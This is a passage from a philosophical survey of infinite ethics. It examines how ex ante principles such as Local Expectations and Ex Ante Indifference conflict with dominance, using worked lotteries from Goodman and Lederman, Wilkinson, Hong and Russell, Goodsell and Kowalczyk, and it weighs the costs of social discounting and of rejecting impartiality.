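The three versions differ in what they take expectations of. Meacham adds up the differences in expected value over single contributions to welfare, such as a moment of happiness or a whole life, and draws a conclusion only if the order of adding doesn't matter. Bostrom describes, without explicitly endorsing, a method that represents each distribution by its infinite list of running totals. Arntzenius adds up expected value inside a region of space and time, then expands the region.

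Meacham objects that Arntzenius's method measures the density of welfare. Suppose infinitely many people could live one to a cubic metre, each with welfare 1/1,000, or one to a cubic kilometre, each with welfare 1,000. Everyone is a million times better off in the second arrangement, but the first has a thousand times as much welfare in any large region, so Arntzenius's method ranks it higher. Ex Ante Indifference, as applied to people, doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on where people live.

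### Groups of one, two, four and eight

Goodman and Lederman use a short numerical example to show how the approach conflicts with dominance. Divide everyone into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads is on the first toss, everyone in the first group gets 1 unit, if it is on the second toss, everyone in the second group does, and so on. Everybody else gets 0. The alternative is a certain distribution:

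| Group | Members | Chance that the group wins | Each member's expected welfare | Each member's welfare in the certain distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 3 | 4 | ⅛ | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| 4 | 8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The table continues in the same way. The lottery gives the first person higher expected welfare than the certain distribution does, and gives everyone else the same expected welfare. By Ex Ante Indifference and Pareto, the lottery is therefore better.

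But the lottery always ends with a finite total, because only one group wins. In the certain distribution, the second group has 2 × ¼ = ½ between them, the third has 4 × ⅛ = ½, and every later group also has ½, so the total is infinite. By the sum preorder, the certain distribution is better than every possible outcome of the lottery, so by dominance it is better than the lottery itself.

We can make the clash more extreme by dividing everyone's welfare in the certain distribution by a million. Its total is still infinite, because adding a millionth of ½ again and again eventually exceeds any finite amount. Everyone after the first person expects a million times as much from the lottery as they would get for certain, and the first person expects ½ rather than nothing. Yet the lottery's outcome is still always worse than the certain distribution.

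(If we turn every gain in the example into a loss, the lottery always ends better than the certain distribution and is worse for the first person. So the half of dominance that Goodman and Lederman assume conflicts with Ex Ante Indifference too.)

The example needs infinitely many possible results. Suppose a lottery has only finitely many, each worse than some distribution v by the sum preorder. In each result, the people who do better than in v gain only a finite total, and the others lose more than that. The same is true of the average of finitely many such results, so the expected distribution is also worse than v. In Goodman and Lederman's example, the winners in each result gain nearly 1 each, which is also a finite total. But each group's total gain multiplied by its chance of winning is nearly ½, and these expected gains add up to infinity across the groups.

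### Pollution without end, and a hotel

Wilkinson gives a more realistic story, *Egregious Energy*. A new energy source would bring great benefits for a limited time, but it would also cause pollution that harms people forever, though less and less. It may take a while to get working, and the longer it takes, the longer the benefits last. The same people exist whether or not we use it. If we divide them in order of time into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, these are the changes in each person's welfare:

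| Who benefits | Chance | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | ½ | 2 | −½ | −¼ | −⅛ |
| Group 2 | ¼ | 0 | 2 | −¼ | −⅛ |
| Group 3 | ⅛ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −⅛ |
| Expected change | | 1 | ¼ | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Everyone expects to gain, so Local Expectations implies that we should use the energy source. But in every row, each group after the lucky one loses 1 unit in total (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛ and so on). So no matter when the source starts working, the total benefit is finite and the total harm is infinite.

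The two answers come from adding up the same numbers in different orders. If we calculate each person's expected change first and then add across people, we get 1 + 2 × ¼ + 4 × 1/16 + … = 2. If we add across people first, every row sums to minus infinity. Arntzenius also states a more cautious condition, which applies only if the sum of people's expected differences is finite in any order. Here the sum is 2 in any order, so the condition still applies and doesn't remove the conflict.

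Wilkinson's objection relies on a principle called *Guaranteed Betterness*, which says that if every possible result of one lottery is better than every possible result of another, the first lottery is better. This principle is weaker than stochastic dominance. It is also harder to deny than Negative Dominance, which the toss between apples and oranges violated. Neither result of that toss was better or worse than what Ann already had, whereas every result of using the energy source is worse than not using it.

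Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, present a third case, the *Social St Petersburg Paradox*. A hotel has infinitely many rooms, each with one guest. The owner can either let a single St Petersburg game determine every guest's welfare, so that they all get the same result, or guarantee 2 units of welfare to the guest in room 1, 4 to the guest in room 2, 8 to the guest in room 3, and so on.

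The game has an infinite expected value for each guest, while the certain option gives each a finite amount, so the game seems better for every guest. But the certain option always ends better. Suppose the first heads comes on the third toss, so that the game would give everyone 8. The certain option makes two guests worse off than this, by 6 and 4, and infinitely many better off, each by at least 8. The same pattern holds whichever toss gives the first heads.

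The hotel case requires unlimited welfare, while the other two keep welfare within fixed limits but require arbitrarily small amounts of it. A defender of Local Expectations could block all three cases by rejecting unlimited welfare and insisting on a smallest unit. But Hong and Russell also prove a general impossibility theorem that assumes neither unlimited welfare nor arbitrarily small amounts of it.

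### Expectations of differences

Wilkinson's alternative, *Expectations of Differences 1*, reverses the order of the calculation. We choose one possible result as a baseline and, for every other result, add up everyone's differences from the baseline. Then we take the expected value of these sums.

For example, suppose that on heads three people have 2, and on tails two of them have 0 and the third has 1. Everyone else has 1 either way. The alternative is 1 for everyone. If tails is the baseline, heads is worth 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the alternative is worth 2. The toss has an expected value of 2½, so it is better. In the energy case, if the baseline is not using the source, every result of using it is worth minus infinity, so we shouldn't use it.

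The rule resembles Colyvan's method of comparing two games by their expected difference, but Colyvan compares their results in each state. Wilkinson measures every result from one fixed baseline, so it doesn't matter which results occur together.

Three axioms imply the rule:

- Stochastic dominance.
- If two lotteries have finite expected totals, the one with the higher expected total is better.
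- Adding the same distribution to every result of both lotteries doesn't change their ranking. This extends Additive Invariance to lotteries.

The rule can't rank two options if their results might differ by infinite amounts in both directions. For example, a fair coin might give everyone 3 on heads and 0 on tails, while the alternative gives 1 to every second person. Heads is then infinitely better than the alternative, and tails is infinitely worse. Wilkinson therefore adds a stronger rule, *Expectations of Differences 2*.

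It generalises a calculation that works for one person. The difference between Ann's expected welfare under two finite lotteries is the area between their graphs. We take each step from one possible welfare level up to the next, multiply its size by the difference between the lotteries' chances of reaching the higher level, and add up the products. With infinite distributions, the steps have no numerical size, but we can sometimes compare them with each other.

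In the example, the lower step, from 0 for everyone to the alternative, adds 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The upper step, from the alternative to 3 for everyone, adds 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. The upper step is more than twice as large as the lower one, because doubling the lower step gives only 2, 0, 2, 0. Compared with the alternative, the toss has a ½ higher chance of completing the upper step and a ½ lower chance of completing the lower one. So the toss is better by more than ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ of a lower step.

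Wilkinson derives this rule from stochastic dominance, the axiom about adding a distribution, independence and *Extrapolated Expectations*. Under this last axiom, if a distribution w is better than one in which everyone has 0, then a lottery that yields w with probability p, and otherwise 0 for everyone, is as good as the distribution in which everyone has p times their welfare in w.

Extrapolated Expectations is a special case of Ex Ante Indifference, and with the other axioms it implies much of the full principle. Suppose A is better than B and a fair coin toss gives one or the other. Subtracting B from both results leaves a toss between A − B and 0 for everyone, which is as good as half of A − B for certain. Adding B back makes the original toss as good as the average of A and B. By independence, we can repeat this for more results. So Ex Ante Indifference holds for every finite lottery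 whose results all rank above or below one another. Wilkinson has to reject it only for infinite lotteries.

### What Wilkinson gives up

Anyone who sides with dominance in these cases must accept that a lottery can be better for everyone and still be worse overall. Hong and Russell find this very odd. They add that, on such views, imposing a small risk of harm on everyone can be worse than imposing a larger risk of the same harm on everyone, which makes it unclear when reducing people's risks is an improvement.

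Goodman and Lederman's numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that under the first option each member of the first group has a ½ chance of losing a year of healthy life, each member of the second a ¼ chance, and so on, with one series of tosses deciding which group loses. Under the second option, everyone is certain to lose a millionth of their expected loss under the first. That is about 16 seconds for anyone in the first group, 8 seconds in the second, and 30 microseconds in the twentieth. Everyone would surely choose the second option. But its total loss is infinite, while the first option always ends with a finite loss, so by dominance we should choose the first.

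Wilkinson's rules also leave some lotteries unranked. Suppose a lottery has a 49% chance of 2 for everyone and otherwise yields 0 for everyone, and the alternative is again 1 for every second person. At 50%, the stronger rule would favour the lottery. At 49%, it doesn't rank the two, because the upper step would have to be at least 51/49 times as large as the lower one. The upper step adds 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, while 51/49 of the lower step is about 1.04, 0, 1.04, 0 and so on, and the sum preorder can't compare these two sequences.

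Wilkinson points out that Local Expectations does no better. Everyone's expected welfare under the lottery is 0.98, so infinitely many people expect slightly less than they would from the alternative and infinitely many expect much more. One could also reply by combining the rule with a stronger ranking of outcomes, such as one that uses people's positions in space and time. But someone who accepts Permutation Invariance, Pareto and Quasi-Independence can't give this reply, because no ranking that satisfies these axioms compares more pairs of distributions with finitely many welfare levels than the sum preorder does.

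Both rules apply only if the same people exist in every outcome. Meacham's version of Local Expectations covers other cases by assigning welfare 0 to anyone who doesn't exist in an outcome, which requires a meaningful zero point for welfare. Hong and Russell note that Wilkinson doesn't prove that the axioms are consistent. The earlier proof about St Petersburg games doesn't show that they conflict, because it subtracts one gamble from another, whereas Wilkinson's axiom only allows adding or subtracting a fixed distribution.

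### Can Local Expectations survive?

A defender might deny that the lottery always ends worse. The infinite totals in the example about lost years come from adding ever smaller amounts, and a defender could naturally doubt that enough lost microseconds would outweigh a lost year.

But defenders of Ex Ante Indifference can't easily say this, because their principle already implies that tiny losses add up. Suppose a million people each lose a millionth of a year for certain. Under the principle, that is exactly as good as a lottery in which one of them, chosen at random, loses a whole year. The hotel case also involves no tiny losses.

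The verdict on the energy source also does not depend on infinite sums. If the first person benefits, that person gains 2, while the next 14 people lose a total of 3. A utilitarian who considered only these 15 people would judge the result worse, and by Pareto the harm to everyone else makes it worse still. A similar calculation with a larger finite number of people works for every other result.

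A defender could instead accept that the lottery always ends worse and reject Guaranteed Betterness. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this more plausible than making everyone's prospects worse. The defender can appeal to the simple argument for Ex Ante Indifference and ask for whose sake we should refuse the energy source if everyone expects to gain from it.

Wilkinson replies first that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, which for someone who adds up welfare is better outcomes. A defender will answer that we care about outcomes for the sake of the people in them. Hong and Russell say more bluntly that a theory that misranks lotteries when we know which will turn out better "seems to be just changing the subject".

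Wilkinson's second reply is that the ranking of lotteries should depend on the ranking of outcomes. If the first person benefits from the energy source, their gain of 2 exactly offsets the losses of the next six people, so by the sum preorder this result is as good as one in which the first seven people have 0 and everyone else loses as before. We can replace every other result in the same way, so that nobody gains. Nobody then has an expected gain and many people have an expected loss, so Local Expectations counts against the lottery it favoured before, even though we only replaced each result with an equally good one.

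This argument has a gap because it requires infinitely many exchanges. After any finite number, people's expected changes still add up to 2, so by Local Expectations the lottery is as good as before. A defender can therefore accept each exchange but deny that we may make them all at once. This means rejecting independence over infinite mixtures, which people who value a St Petersburg game above each of its prizes already have to do.

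Local Expectations faces a more damaging problem when we consider what officials could learn. Suppose they could find out when the energy source would start working before deciding whether to use it. They would refuse to use it whatever they learned. Yet if they follow Local Expectations, they have to approve it while ignorant, knowing this. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, that we should decide as we would with full information, therefore gives even utilitarians a reason to refuse the energy source. It gave them no reason to refuse the risky medicine, because the medicine's total was higher in each state.

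Finally, suppose we cut the lottery short, so that if the first hundred tosses all land tails, the project is cancelled and nothing changes. Then the people after the hundredth group cannot benefit. They each expect to lose, and their expected losses add up to infinity. Local Expectations therefore implies that we should refuse, as it would if the cut-off came after a million tosses. Restoring the full lottery only replaces a minute chance that nothing happens with a minute chance of results that are all worse than that. According to Local Expectations, this change for the worse turns a lottery we should refuse into one we should accept.

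The best remaining defence is to restrict the principle to finite lotteries. Meacham assumes only finitely many states from the start, to set aside other puzzles about infinity, so none of these cases is a counterexample to the proposal as stated. The restriction matters little in the energy case, because the verdict is the same at every cut-off and we could reasonably extend it to the full lottery.

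However, this extension contradicts the simple argument for Ex Ante Indifference. With any cut-off, infinitely many people have a reason to complain about the energy source, whereas nobody does in the full lottery. Someone who refuses the full lottery therefore does so for no particular person's sake, and can't object to egalitarians merely for preferring one lottery to another that is just as good for everyone.

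## Cakes for one team or for both: equal chances, unequal totals

A defender of Ex Ante Indifference might attribute the problems in the energy source and hotel cases to infinite distributions, which are hard to rank even without risk. In both cases, infinitely many people end up better off under one option than under the other. *Two Teams*, an example Hong and Russell published in *Noûs* in November 2024, avoids this because everyone's welfare is either 0 or 1 and only finitely many people ever win anything.

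The hotel's infinitely many guests belong to a Red team or a Blue team. Each team consists of cohorts with 2 members, 16 members, 512 members and so on, so that cohort *n* has 2 to the power *n*² members. A cake is worth 1 to anyone. Someone tosses a coin to choose a team, then tosses another coin until it lands heads. The owner can use these tosses in two ways:

- Under *One Team Wins*, if the first heads is on toss *n*, everyone in cohort *n* of the chosen team gets a cake.
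- Under *Both Teams Can Win*, the choice of team makes no difference. If the first toss lands heads, nobody gets a cake. If the first heads is on toss *n* + 1, everyone in cohort *n* of both teams gets one.

| First heads | Chance | One Team Wins | Cakes | Both Teams Can Win | Cakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss 1 | ½ | cohort 1 of one team | 2 | nobody | 0 |
| Toss 2 | ¼ | cohort 2 of one team | 16 | cohort 1 of both teams | 4 |
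| Toss 3 | ⅛ | cohort 3 of one team | 512 | cohort 2 of both teams | 32 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | cohort 4 of one team | 65,536 | cohort 3 of both teams | 1,024 |

Under One Team Wins, a member of cohort *n* gets a cake if the coin picks their team (probability ½) and the first heads is on toss *n* (probability 1/2ⁿ), so their chance of a cake is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Under Both Teams Can Win, they get a cake if the first heads is on toss *n* + 1, which also has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Every guest therefore has the same expected welfare under both schemes, so Ex Ante Indifference implies that the schemes are equally good.

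But One Team Wins always yields more cakes. On toss *n* + 1 it yields 2 to the power (*n* + 1)², while the other lottery yields 2 to the power *n*² + 1. The first exponent is larger by 2*n*. If more cakes are better, One Team Wins is better by statewise dominance.

The guests' prospects are identical, not just equal on average, so the conflict already arises for Anteriority, and rejecting risk neutrality does not avoid it.

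### Where the extra cakes come from

Multiplying each number of cakes by its chance gives the expected number of cakes from each toss:

| First heads | One Team Wins | Both Teams Can Win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Toss 3 | 64 | 4 |
| Toss 4 | 4,096 | 64 |

The two columns contain the same numbers, but each appears one toss later under Both Teams Can Win. Both columns add up to infinity, so the delay does not affect the totals.

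If we stop the game after three tosses and give nobody a cake when all three land tails, the expected number of cakes is 69 under One Team Wins and 5 under Both Teams Can Win. The difference of 64 comes from the 1,024 members of the two third cohorts, who each have a 1/16 chance of a cake under One Team Wins and no chance under Both Teams Can Win. One Team Wins is better for them, so the conflict disappears. To make their chances equal again, we would need to add a result with probability 1/16 in which all 1,024 get a cake under Both Teams Can Win and nobody gets one under One Team Wins. The full game has no such result, because under One Team Wins there is always a larger cohort to win.

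The cohorts don't have to grow this fast. One Team Wins hands out more cakes on every toss as long as each cohort is more than twice as large as the one before, as with 1, 3, 9 and 27 members. Each cohort is half as likely to get cakes as the one before, so its expected number of cakes is larger than the previous cohort's, and the expected total over all cohorts is infinite. If every cohort had two members, the expected total would be 2 cakes under either scheme. One Team Wins would always hand out 2 cakes, and its rival would hand out 4 or none with equal probability.

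### Why a finite expected total prevents the conflict

Suppose that nobody's welfare is ever below 0, and that lotteries F and G give every person the same expected welfare. If the expected total welfare is finite, F's total cannot be higher than G's in every state. The proof has four steps:

1. For each lottery, draw a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. Each entry is the state's probability multiplied by the person's welfare in that state.
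2. Each row adds up to one person's expected welfare. Each column adds up to the state's probability multiplied by the total welfare in that state, so the columns together add up to the expected total.
3. The rows and the columns have the same grand total. Any finite collection of entries lies in finitely many rows, so it cannot add up to more than the rows do. By taking enough entries from enough rows, we can also get as close to the rows' total as we like. The rows' total is therefore the smallest number that no finite collection exceeds (or infinity, if there is no such number). The same reasoning applies to the columns.
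4. F and G have the same row totals, so they have the same expected total T. If F's total were higher in every state, the expected difference between them would be positive. But if T is finite, the expected difference is T − T = 0.

Step 4 fails if T is infinite, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. This is what happens in Two Teams.

Step 3 requires that no entry is negative. If people can also lose welfare, the expected total gain and the expected total loss must both be finite. The energy source violates this condition because its expected benefit and expected harm are both infinite.

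The condition still allows some infinite populations, such as a lottery that gives person *n* a 1/2ⁿ chance of a cake. We can also measure gains and losses relative to any fixed distribution, so infinitely many people may be well off, as long as the expected total departure from it is finite.

However, it may be hard to know whether a real decision meets the condition. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, but we don't know how large the risk is. If the annual risk is *r*, we can expect humanity to last about 1/*r* years. As *Evaluating the Infinite* points out, if every value of *r* from zero up to some limit is equally likely, the average of 1/*r* is infinite, even though each risk above zero gives a finite expected duration.

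The philosopher Toby Ord's method of comparing infinite sums with hyperreal numbers doesn't settle the dispute between the two schemes, because the result depends on how we group the expected cakes. If we add them toss by toss, the running totals are 1, 5, 69 and so on for One Team Wins and 0, 1, 5 and so on for its rival, so One Team Wins has the larger total. If we add them cohort by cohort, the amounts are 1, 4, 64 and so on for both schemes, so the totals are equal. Ord acknowledges that sums over possibilities, times and places cannot yet be combined consistently. For example, a world with an infinite amount ω of welfare at every time should be worth ω × ω, but the method already gives that value to a world with 1, 3, 5 and so on at successive times, which is worse at every time.

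### A theorem without numbers

Two Teams assumes that a cake is equally good for everyone and that only the number of cakes matters. Hong and Russell prove a theorem that needs neither assumption. They choose a baseline life for each person, which we can think of as a fairly good one, and consider changes from it. Four conditions turn out to be inconsistent:

- *Ex Ante Pareto*: if one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall.
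- *Statewise Dominance*: if one lottery turns out better than another in every state, it is better.
- *Interpersonal Compensation*: for any outcome in which only finitely many people depart from their baselines, there is a better outcome in which only some finite group of other people do.
- *Stochastic Compensation*: suppose someone will get a certain good if event E happens. If event F is at least as likely as E, there is some good such that getting it if F happens is at least as good for that person.

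The proof builds a version of Two Teams, choosing the groups and the goods as it goes along:

1. If the first toss lands heads, Both Teams Can Win leaves everyone at the baseline. By Interpersonal Compensation, we can find goods for a finite Red group that make the outcome better than this, and goods for a separate Blue group that do the same. Under One Team Wins, the chosen team's group gets its goods.
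2. Each member of these groups has a ¼ chance under One Team Wins. The chance that the first heads is on toss 2 is also ¼. By Stochastic Compensation, there are goods that are at least as good for each of them if Both Teams Can Win provides them on toss 2.
3. On toss 2, Both Teams Can Win now gives something to both of the first groups. By Interpersonal Compensation, we can find a new Red group and a new Blue group, and goods for either that would be better than this. Under One Team Wins, the chosen team's new group gets its goods on toss 2.
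4. Each member of the new groups has a ⅛ chance, which is also the chance that the first heads is on toss 3. We can therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

One Team Wins has a better outcome than Both Teams Can Win in every state, so Statewise Dominance implies that it is better. But Both Teams Can Win is at least as good for every person, so Ex Ante Pareto implies that it is at least as good overall.

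The two compensation conditions are much weaker than the assumptions behind utilitarianism. Stochastic Compensation holds for anyone who thinks that a larger chance of a good is at least as good as a smaller chance of the same good, including people who are averse to risk in the way Buchak's theory allows. The theorem doesn't require numerical probabilities, as long as we can always divide an event into two equally likely parts, for example by tossing another coin.

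Interpersonal Compensation allows us to care about equality, since it leaves open that only benefits spread at least as evenly can make up for a loss. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an electrician is left to suffer terrible shocks so that a huge television audience can be entertained. Interpersonal Compensation doesn't imply that this could be justified, because its baseline is a good life without such suffering. It implies only that some gains to other people, perhaps far greater ones to far more people, could make up for the electrician missing out on something good.

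The conflict can also arise when one option is strictly better for everyone. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, describes an infinite row of people in danger and two ways to help them:

| Chance | Rescue from the front | Rescue further back | Number saved either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | person 1 | person 2 | 1 |
| 2/9 | persons 1–2 | persons 3–4 | 2 |
| 4/27 | persons 1–4 | persons 5–8 | 4 |
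| 8/81 | persons 1–8 | persons 9–16 | 8 |

Rescuing from the front saves person 1 for certain, while the alternative never does. It also doubles everyone else's chance of survival (2/3 instead of 1/3 for person 2, 4/9 instead of 2/9 for persons 3 and 4, and so on). Yet both plans save the same number of people in every state, and the expected number of survivors is again infinite. If the number saved is all that matters, the plans are equally good in every state, so it is hard to see how one could be better.

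### People who may never exist

Goodsell had already found a conflict of this kind in which every outcome contains only finitely many people. He uses a form of Anteriority on which two lotteries are equally good if every possible person is equally likely to exist under both and, if they exist, has the same chance of reaching each welfare level. Unlike Ex Ante Indifference, this principle doesn't require assigning a welfare level to people who never exist.

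In Goodsell's story, *Planetary Prospects*, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and records the number of tosses, *n*. God then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative will set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. We have to set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Everyone created will have the same welfare. New people will appear on exactly one planet if we choose the red button, and on both or neither if we choose the blue one.

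Suppose that adding two people at this level makes the world better. (The argument works equally well if it makes the world worse.) Goodsell compares six prospects, A to F, of which C is the result of choosing red and D the result of choosing blue:

| Prospect | Chance ¼ | Chance ¼ | Chance ⅛ | Chance ⅛ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2 Jovians | 2 Jovians | 4 Jovians | 4 Jovians |
| C (red) | 2 Jovians | 2 Saturnians | 4 Jovians | 4 Saturnians |
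| D (blue) | nobody | 2 Jovians, 2 Saturnians | nobody | 4 Jovians, 4 Saturnians |
| E and F | nobody | 4 Jovians | nobody | 8 Jovians |

A is B with identical results combined, and F is E with identical results combined, so each pair offers the same chances of the same outcomes. B and C are equally good because replacing Jovians with as many equally well-off Saturnians makes no difference, and D and E are equally good for the same reason. C and D give every possible person the same chance of existing, so by Anteriority they are equally good too. So A and F are equally good.

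But A has a ½ chance of 2 Jovians, ¼ of 4, ⅛ of 8 and so on, while F has a ½ chance of nobody, ¼ of 4 Jovians, ⅛ of 8 and so on. The only difference is that A creates 2 Jovians where F creates nobody, so A is better by stochastic dominance.

Goodsell thinks the step from C to D is by far the weakest, so he rejects Anteriority. If the new lives are good, we should choose the red button, even though this gives no possible person a better chance of existing or of a better life. Ex post egalitarians can't explain this by appealing to inequality, because the contradiction still follows if everyone who ever exists has the same welfare. It therefore also affects egalitarians who would keep Anteriority for lotteries that never produce inequality.

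In this case, what we should do on Jupiter depends on what Saturn's representative does, even though neither choice affects the other planet. This weakens a well-known objection by Parfit to ranking populations by average welfare. If we rank them that way, whether we should have children depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Goodsell imagines that God's tosses happened long ago and that Ramesses II set the other button. Research into ancient Egypt could then be relevant to our choice even if we reject ranking by average welfare.

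Goodsell's fallback is *Finite Anteriority*, which applies only if finitely many possible people have any chance of existing. He reports that it is consistent with the other principles in his argument, and it still covers most of the standard problems about population. It also allows a step in one of the arguments by Tarsney and colleagues, who replace the people in each state of a finite lottery with equally well-off people who exist in no other state, then move everyone into a single state. That state then has a possibly huge population and the others have nobody, so two finite lotteries can be compared by comparing two populations.

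But a limit on the number of people gets some cases wrong. Goodsell's lotteries for Ann and Bob involve only two people and still conflict with dominance if we rank outcomes by total welfare. Finite Anteriority excludes some harmless lotteries, such as one in which possible person *n* has a 1/2ⁿ chance of existing with a welfare of 1. A limit on expected total welfare handles both examples correctly, though it requires a zero point for welfare.

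### Giving up dominance

The four conditions of Hong and Russell's theorem are inconsistent, so we have to reject at least one, and they consider the drawbacks of rejecting each.

The methods of Arntzenius and Bostrom violate Statewise Dominance because they imply Local Expectations, which makes the two schemes equally good. Suppose Both Teams Can Win also guarantees one guest a crumb worth a thousandth of a cake. It is now better for that guest and just as good for everyone else, so it counts as better overall. Yet it hands out only the crumb where the other scheme would hand out 2 cakes, 4 cakes and a crumb where the other would hand out 16, and so on. It is therefore certain to feed far fewer guests.

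Hong and Russell regard such violations as a defect that the methods' proponents did not want. But Ord accepts a related violation in *Evaluating the Infinite*. He gives the St Petersburg game an infinite value, though all its possible results are finite. His best guess is that, in infinite cases, we should give up the rule that a lottery is never worth more than every outcome it might yield.

### Changing how small chances count

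Trying to solve the problem by treating every chance below some threshold as zero causes trouble even in finite cases. Suppose we ignore one-in-a-million chances, and a million people each have one ticket in a lottery for one cake. The lottery is then no better than nothing for any of them, so by Ex Ante Pareto it is no better than nothing overall. But someone is certain to get a cake, which is better than nobody getting one.

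Many subtler ways of discounting small chances still satisfy Stochastic Compensation, because they never give a larger chance of a good less weight than a smaller chance of it. To escape the theorem, we have to ignore some states for a reason other than their probability. Some philosophers, including Andrew Bacon and Hong himself, have explored decision theories on which we may ignore possibilities that are too remote from the actual world. On such a theory, we might ignore a long run of tails but not an equally unlikely mixed sequence.

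Suppose we ignore every case in which the first 20 tosses all land tails. The members of cohort 20 can then win under One Team Wins, but we ignore the only case in which they would win under Both Teams Can Win. One Team Wins is now better for them, which removes the conflict in the same way as stopping the game early.

This theory has a strange implication about what is good for these guests. Suppose the owner changes Both Teams Can Win so that everyone gets a hundred cakes if the first 20 tosses land tails. A member of cohort 20 now has about a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred cakes. The theory implies that One Team Wins is still better for them, even though it gives them only about a one-in-two-million chance of a single cake.

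Defenders of Ex Ante Indifference can't take this route, because it assigns different values to two lotteries that give everyone the same chances. Other theories that give small chances less weight face another problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of enormous potential, it recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

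### Giving up trade-offs or impartiality

If swapping two people's welfare levels always leaves an outcome equally good, we can make up for some people's losses by giving the same goods to others, and by Pareto, giving the others slightly more makes the outcome better. So anyone who rejects Interpersonal Compensation has to say it sometimes matters who gets what. They can either count some people for more than others or treat the outcomes before and after the swap as incomparable.

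One way to count people unequally is *social discounting*, which multiplies each person's welfare by a fixed weight, using weights that add up to a finite number. If everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1, the weighted total can never exceed that number, so its expected value is finite. The proof with rows and columns then shows that neither scheme can have the higher weighted total in every state. There must be some states in which Both Teams Can Win does better, because its fewer cakes go to people with larger weights.

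This ranking satisfies Ex Ante Indifference in full, together with both kinds of dominance and independence. But under it, a tiny benefit to one person can outweigh the greatest possible benefit to infinitely many others. If the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, raising the first person's welfare by 0.01 counts for 0.005, while raising everyone after the eighth person from 0 to 1 counts for only about 0.004.

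Economists often discount future welfare in this way. Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, gives the example of a 1% annual rate, at which a harm to 99 people today is worse than the same harm to 2 million people in a thousand years. He considers two ways to make the view less objectionable. The rate could be extremely small, so that only people very far away in time count for noticeably less. It could also be vague which weights are correct, so that nobody definitely counts for less than anybody else.

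*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) also argues that we have to give up impartiality if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people. It concludes that value is *agent-relative*, meaning that which outcomes are better can depend on whose point of view we take. This might make unequal weights easier to accept, because there would be no single ranking of people by importance. But then two people who disagree about which outcome is better could both be right, and it becomes less clear what "better overall" means.

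If we choose incomparability instead, the simplest view is that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for everyone. This view treats everyone alike, and we can extend it to lotteries by comparing each person's expected welfare. It satisfies Ex Ante Indifference too, but it implies very little about what to do. On this view, for example, saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer ends up slightly worse off because their shoes get muddy.

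There are few plausible positions between this view and unequal weights. Suppose we accept Permutation Invariance, and consider only outcomes in which each person either gets a cake or doesn't. Hong and Russell show that anyone who also accepts Pareto but rejects Interpersonal Compensation for such outcomes must accept that, for some number *n*, one outcome cannot be as good as another if at least *n* people are worse off in it, however many others gain. It is hard to think of a reason to choose any *n* other than 1.

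### Giving up the ex ante principle

Wilkinson's rules satisfy dominance and treat people impartially, so they violate Ex Ante Pareto. Goodsell's view, which rejects Anteriority, violates it too. Some people might reject Ex Ante Pareto because they think individuals don't matter in themselves. Suppose there is one person at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who cares only about the pattern of welfare would say that nothing has improved, although everyone is better off. Others accept that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it, and reject only Ex Ante Pareto, which is about people's chances.

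Rejecting the ex ante principle weakens the case for utilitarianism. As Russell points out, Harsanyi's argument, which Broome has defended, relies on Pareto and dominance together. Rejecting the principle also undermines more modest arguments, including Kowalczyk's argument about a rescue boat. The boat is certain to save one person if it heads for a small island, and has a ⅓ chance of saving four people if it heads for a large one. Suppose that we know the names of all five people but not who is on which island. Each has a 3/15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one, so heading for the large island is better. It shouldn't matter who is where, so heading for the large island is also better when we do know. If the large island has enough people, the argument works for any chance of reaching it, however small. Anyone who wants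 to keep this argument must restrict the ex ante principle to finite cases instead of rejecting it.

Russell describes another cost, which resembles the puzzle about Jupiter and Saturn. Each of two planets has dangerous material that will eventually cause suffering:

| Number of generations that suffer on a planet | Chance if it leaves the material alone | Chance if it buries the material |
| --- | --- | --- |
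| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 4/27 | 1/9 |
| 8 | 8/81 | 2/27 |

Each planet, considered alone, should bury the material, because burying it makes every bad result less likely. But if both planets bury it, the same random process spares one of them and makes the other suffer for twice as many generations. If generations are of equal size, exactly as many people suffer as if both planets had left the material alone. So someone who accepts dominance and impartiality has to reject *Separability*, the principle that we can ignore a part of the universe if its prospects are the same whatever we do. In principle, they may need to know about everyone who exists to compare two options that affect only a few people.

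Russell also considers whether each approach can avoid *Pascal's Principle*, the view that any increase in the chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite gain. Under this principle, we would have to give up a utopia that lasts a trillion trillion years for a tiny chance of one that lasts forever.

| | Discount distant people | Reject dominance | Reject the ex ante principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
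| Impartiality | no | yes | yes |
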